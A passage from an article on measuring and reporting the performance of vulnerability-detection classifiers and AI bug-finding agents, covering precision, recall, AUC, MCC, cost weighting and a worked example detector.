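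The precision across all 37,966 candidates is less certain. It would be 16% if all the unreviewed candidates were false and 99% if they were all real. Anthropic gives priority to critical and high-severity findings, so the reviewed candidates probably aren't a random sample. Checking 400 randomly chosen candidates would estimate the overall precision to within about three percentage points if it were near 90%.

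Precision also depends on who decides what counts as a vulnerability. In November 2026, the maintainers of the data-transfer tool curl received 45 claimed vulnerabilities from OSS Scanner, Anthropic's scanning service for open-source projects. Stenberg (2026) reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that they accepted five as vulnerabilities and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Of the other four, three weren't bugs and one was completely wrong. Precision was therefore 11% for vulnerabilities and 91% for bugs of any kind.

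The security firms used a broader definition of a correct report than curl did. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the firms' confirmed findings include duplicates and real flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix. The two sets also differ in severity, as Anthropic itself rated 44 of the 45 curl findings as low. A precision figure for an agent therefore needs a definition of a correct report and the name of whoever applied it.

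Counts of fixed bugs depend less on a reviewer's opinion, but they lag behind reports because maintainers need time to write and release patches. A low share of fixes is therefore weak evidence of low precision. Maintainers had patched 629 of the 5,087 vulnerabilities that Anthropic had reported to them, or 12%. A critical recount, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), found only 217 entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger of findings, along with 419 withdrawn entries and about 1,654 duplicates. A duplicate can be a real flaw and so count towards precision, but it adds no new discovery. A report on an agent should therefore give the number of distinct bugs as well as the number of reports.

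Measuring recall requires a list of known flaws. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports recall on the CyberGym benchmark, where language models found under 20% of the vulnerabilities at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026.

Organisers can also plant flaws. For the 2025 finals of the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA, they put 63 artificial vulnerabilities into real open-source projects. The teams also found 18 that nobody had planted. Counting every report outside the planted list as a false positive would have penalised those discoveries, so reviewers still have to check the extra reports before anyone calculates precision.

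### A procedure for reporting a classifier

1. State the prevalence of the test set and of the code on which people will use the classifier. The example detector's test set has one vulnerable function in 100, while a team might expect one in 500. If nobody knows the future prevalence, give results for a range.

2. Fix the threshold on validation data. Suppose a test set has ten functions, one of them vulnerable, and a detector gives them random scores. A researcher who picks the best threshold after seeing the test results gets an average MCC of 0.37, although any threshold fixed in advance would average 0. The effect is smaller on larger test sets, but several published ones contain fewer than ten vulnerable functions.

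3. Give the confusion matrix at that threshold. A typical experiment in the audit tested five classifiers on ten data sets with three measures, which makes 150 numbers. The confusion matrices would take 200 numbers, and readers could calculate any threshold measure from them. Both Destefanis and colleagues and Ristea and colleagues recommend publishing the matrices. Publishing each item's label and score is better still, because AUC and paired comparisons of two detectors need them.

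4. Give AUC to describe the ranking. If reviewers will read only the highest-scoring items, add recall at several low false positive rates.

5. Give MCC, precision and recall at the fixed threshold.

6. Recalculate precision for the expected prevalence, using the measured recall and false positive rate.

7. Add intervals, and show how much the results vary between runs and between projects. In the audit, only 32 of the 83 papers with repeated results reported any spread. Researchers who compare many classifiers with significance tests should also correct for the number of tests. The median paper that used such tests ran 24 of them, and 18 of the 46 papers made no correction. If no classifier truly differed from another, 24 independent tests at the 5% level would still produce at least one "significant" result 71% of the time.

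8. Include trivial baselines, such as flagging nothing, flagging everything and ranking functions by length, which was enough to match a published classifier on one NASA project.

None of these steps can correct for a test set that overlaps the training data. Destefanis and colleagues found 24 papers that reported no test on separate data and seven in which they couldn't tell whether there was one. Both teams prefer a split by date or by project when it resembles the intended use. If anyone will read the scores as probabilities, the report also needs a measure of calibration.

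### The example detector's report

The next table applies the procedure to the example detector, assuming that its developers fixed both thresholds on validation data. The test set has 10,000 functions, 100 of them vulnerable, but the developers expect one vulnerable function in 500 in practice. Brackets show 95% intervals. AUC and the results at the stricter threshold assume normally distributed scores. The last column counts a missed flaw as 20 false alarms and is scaled so that having no detector gives 1.

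| | Flaws found / false alarms | AUC | Recall | Precision | MCC | Precision at one in 500 | Cost at one in 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual threshold | 80 / 495 | 0.96 (0.94 to 0.98) | 80% (71 to 87%) | 14% (11 to 17%) | 0.32 (0.28 to 0.36) | 3% | 1.45 |
| Stricter threshold | 46 / 50 | 0.96 (0.94 to 0.98) | 46% (37 to 56%) | 48% (38 to 58%) | 0.46 (0.38 to 0.55) | 16% | 0.66 |
| Flag nothing | 0 / 0 | 0.50 | 0% | Undefined | 0 | Undefined | 1.00 |
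| Flag everything | 100 / 9,900 | 0.50 | 100% | 1% | 0 | 0.2% | 25 |

The counts show that reviewers would have to check 575 functions at the usual threshold and 96 at the stricter one. Given the totals of 100 vulnerable and 9,900 safe functions, a reader can also use the counts to complete the confusion matrix and calculate other measures, such as informedness.

AUC is the only column that describes the ranking as a whole, so it is the same at both thresholds. A developer can use it to compare this detector with another before choosing a threshold. AUC does not show that the usual threshold costs more than having no detector.

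Recall shows how many flaws remain in the code, which matters most to a team that has to find nearly all of them. It also has the widest intervals of any column, relative to the decisions that depend on it. With only 100 vulnerable functions in the test set, the detector's true recall at the usual threshold could plausibly be as low as 71%.

Precision is the share of flagged functions that have a real flaw. The team's reviewers will see the precision calculated for one flawed function in 500, not the precision measured on the test set, which describes only the experiment. At the usual threshold, they would read about 32 flagged functions for each real flaw they find.

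MCC is the only column that combines both kinds of error in one number and gives both baselines a score of 0. If recall were the only measure, flagging everything would be the best policy. But the team didn't choose how MCC weights misses relative to false alarms, so the table also needs a cost.

Only the cost column includes the harm of a missed flaw. Its value depends on the assumed 20 to 1 ratio, so a report should state the ratio or show the results for several ratios.

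A team that can review only a fixed amount of code may also want PofBx, which *Bringing Order Amidst Chaos* (Esposito, 2025) describes as the percentage of bugs that a developer can find by inspecting the top x percent of the code. The example detector's top 1% of functions contains about 47 of the 100 flaws, and its top 5% contains about 78. These percentages are based on the number of functions. A detector that ranks long functions first would look worse if they were based on lines of code, so Esposito adjusts such measures for the size of each item.

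### Where the recommendations conflict

The sharpest disagreement is about ROC AUC. Destefanis and colleagues recommend AUC or MCC because guessing gets a fixed score on both. Ristea and colleagues call ROC AUC misleading for rare vulnerabilities, because it depends on the false positive rate, and recommend the area under the precision-recall curve. They also recommend recall at a fixed false positive rate, which is a point on the ROC curve. Their objection therefore applies to averaging over false positive rates that no team would accept, and recall at an acceptably low rate is still useful.

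Destefanis and colleagues want a measure that gives guessing a fixed value, but AUPRC does not. Reporting both ROC AUC and AUPRC with the prevalence still meets both teams' main concerns and adds only two numbers.

The teams also disagree about F1. Ristea and colleagues would keep it so that readers can compare new results with older papers. Destefanis and colleagues advise against it, though their audit didn't fault papers that reported such a measure with a warning. The disagreement matters little in practice if the confusion matrix is available, because readers can calculate F1 from it. Destefanis and colleagues also accept that MCC becomes less reliable when the positive class is extremely rare, which is another reason to report recall and the false positive rate alongside MCC.

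For pairs of vulnerable and patched functions, Ristea and colleagues recommend reporting the share of pairs in which a model classifies both functions correctly, along with a confusion matrix of the paired functions. Cichoń and Dmitruk showed that guessing also gets some pairs right. Readers can use the confusion matrix to calculate informedness, which corrects for guessing.

Ristea and colleagues advise against measuring an agent's success by newly published vulnerability records. Each record looks like proof of a real discovery, but the measure rewards people for filing spurious reports. A count of accepted reports is more informative when given with the number rejected, as in the curl figures.

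### Why perplexity belongs in its own table

A total score combining perplexity and MCC, which a developer might use to choose one model for writing and checking code, would depend on arbitrary choices, including the unit. In the next table, Model A predicts code better and Model B classifies it better. Dividing MCC by perplexity gives a higher score to a model that does well on both.

| | Perplexity | Bits per token | MCC | MCC / perplexity | MCC / bits per token |
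|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1.5 | 0.58 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.51 |
| Model B | 2.0 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.23 | 0.45 |

Model B ranks higher if the formula uses perplexity, and Model A ranks higher if it uses bits per token, although both columns describe the same predictions. A weighted sum of the measures has a similar problem, because nobody has a sound basis for deciding how much a given fall in perplexity should count relative to a rise in MCC. MCC also changes with the prevalence of the test set, so the total could change even if neither model had.

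A report can sensibly combine pass rate with a detector's error rates, because both describe mistakes that waste somebody's time. Suppose a model writes 100 programs with a pass rate of 80%, and a detector with the example detector's recall and false positive rate flags the faulty ones. The detector would catch 16 of the 20 faulty programs, miss four, and send four correct ones for needless review. A team can estimate the cost of each outcome. Perplexity doesn't enter the calculation, although it may have helped the developers choose which model to train.
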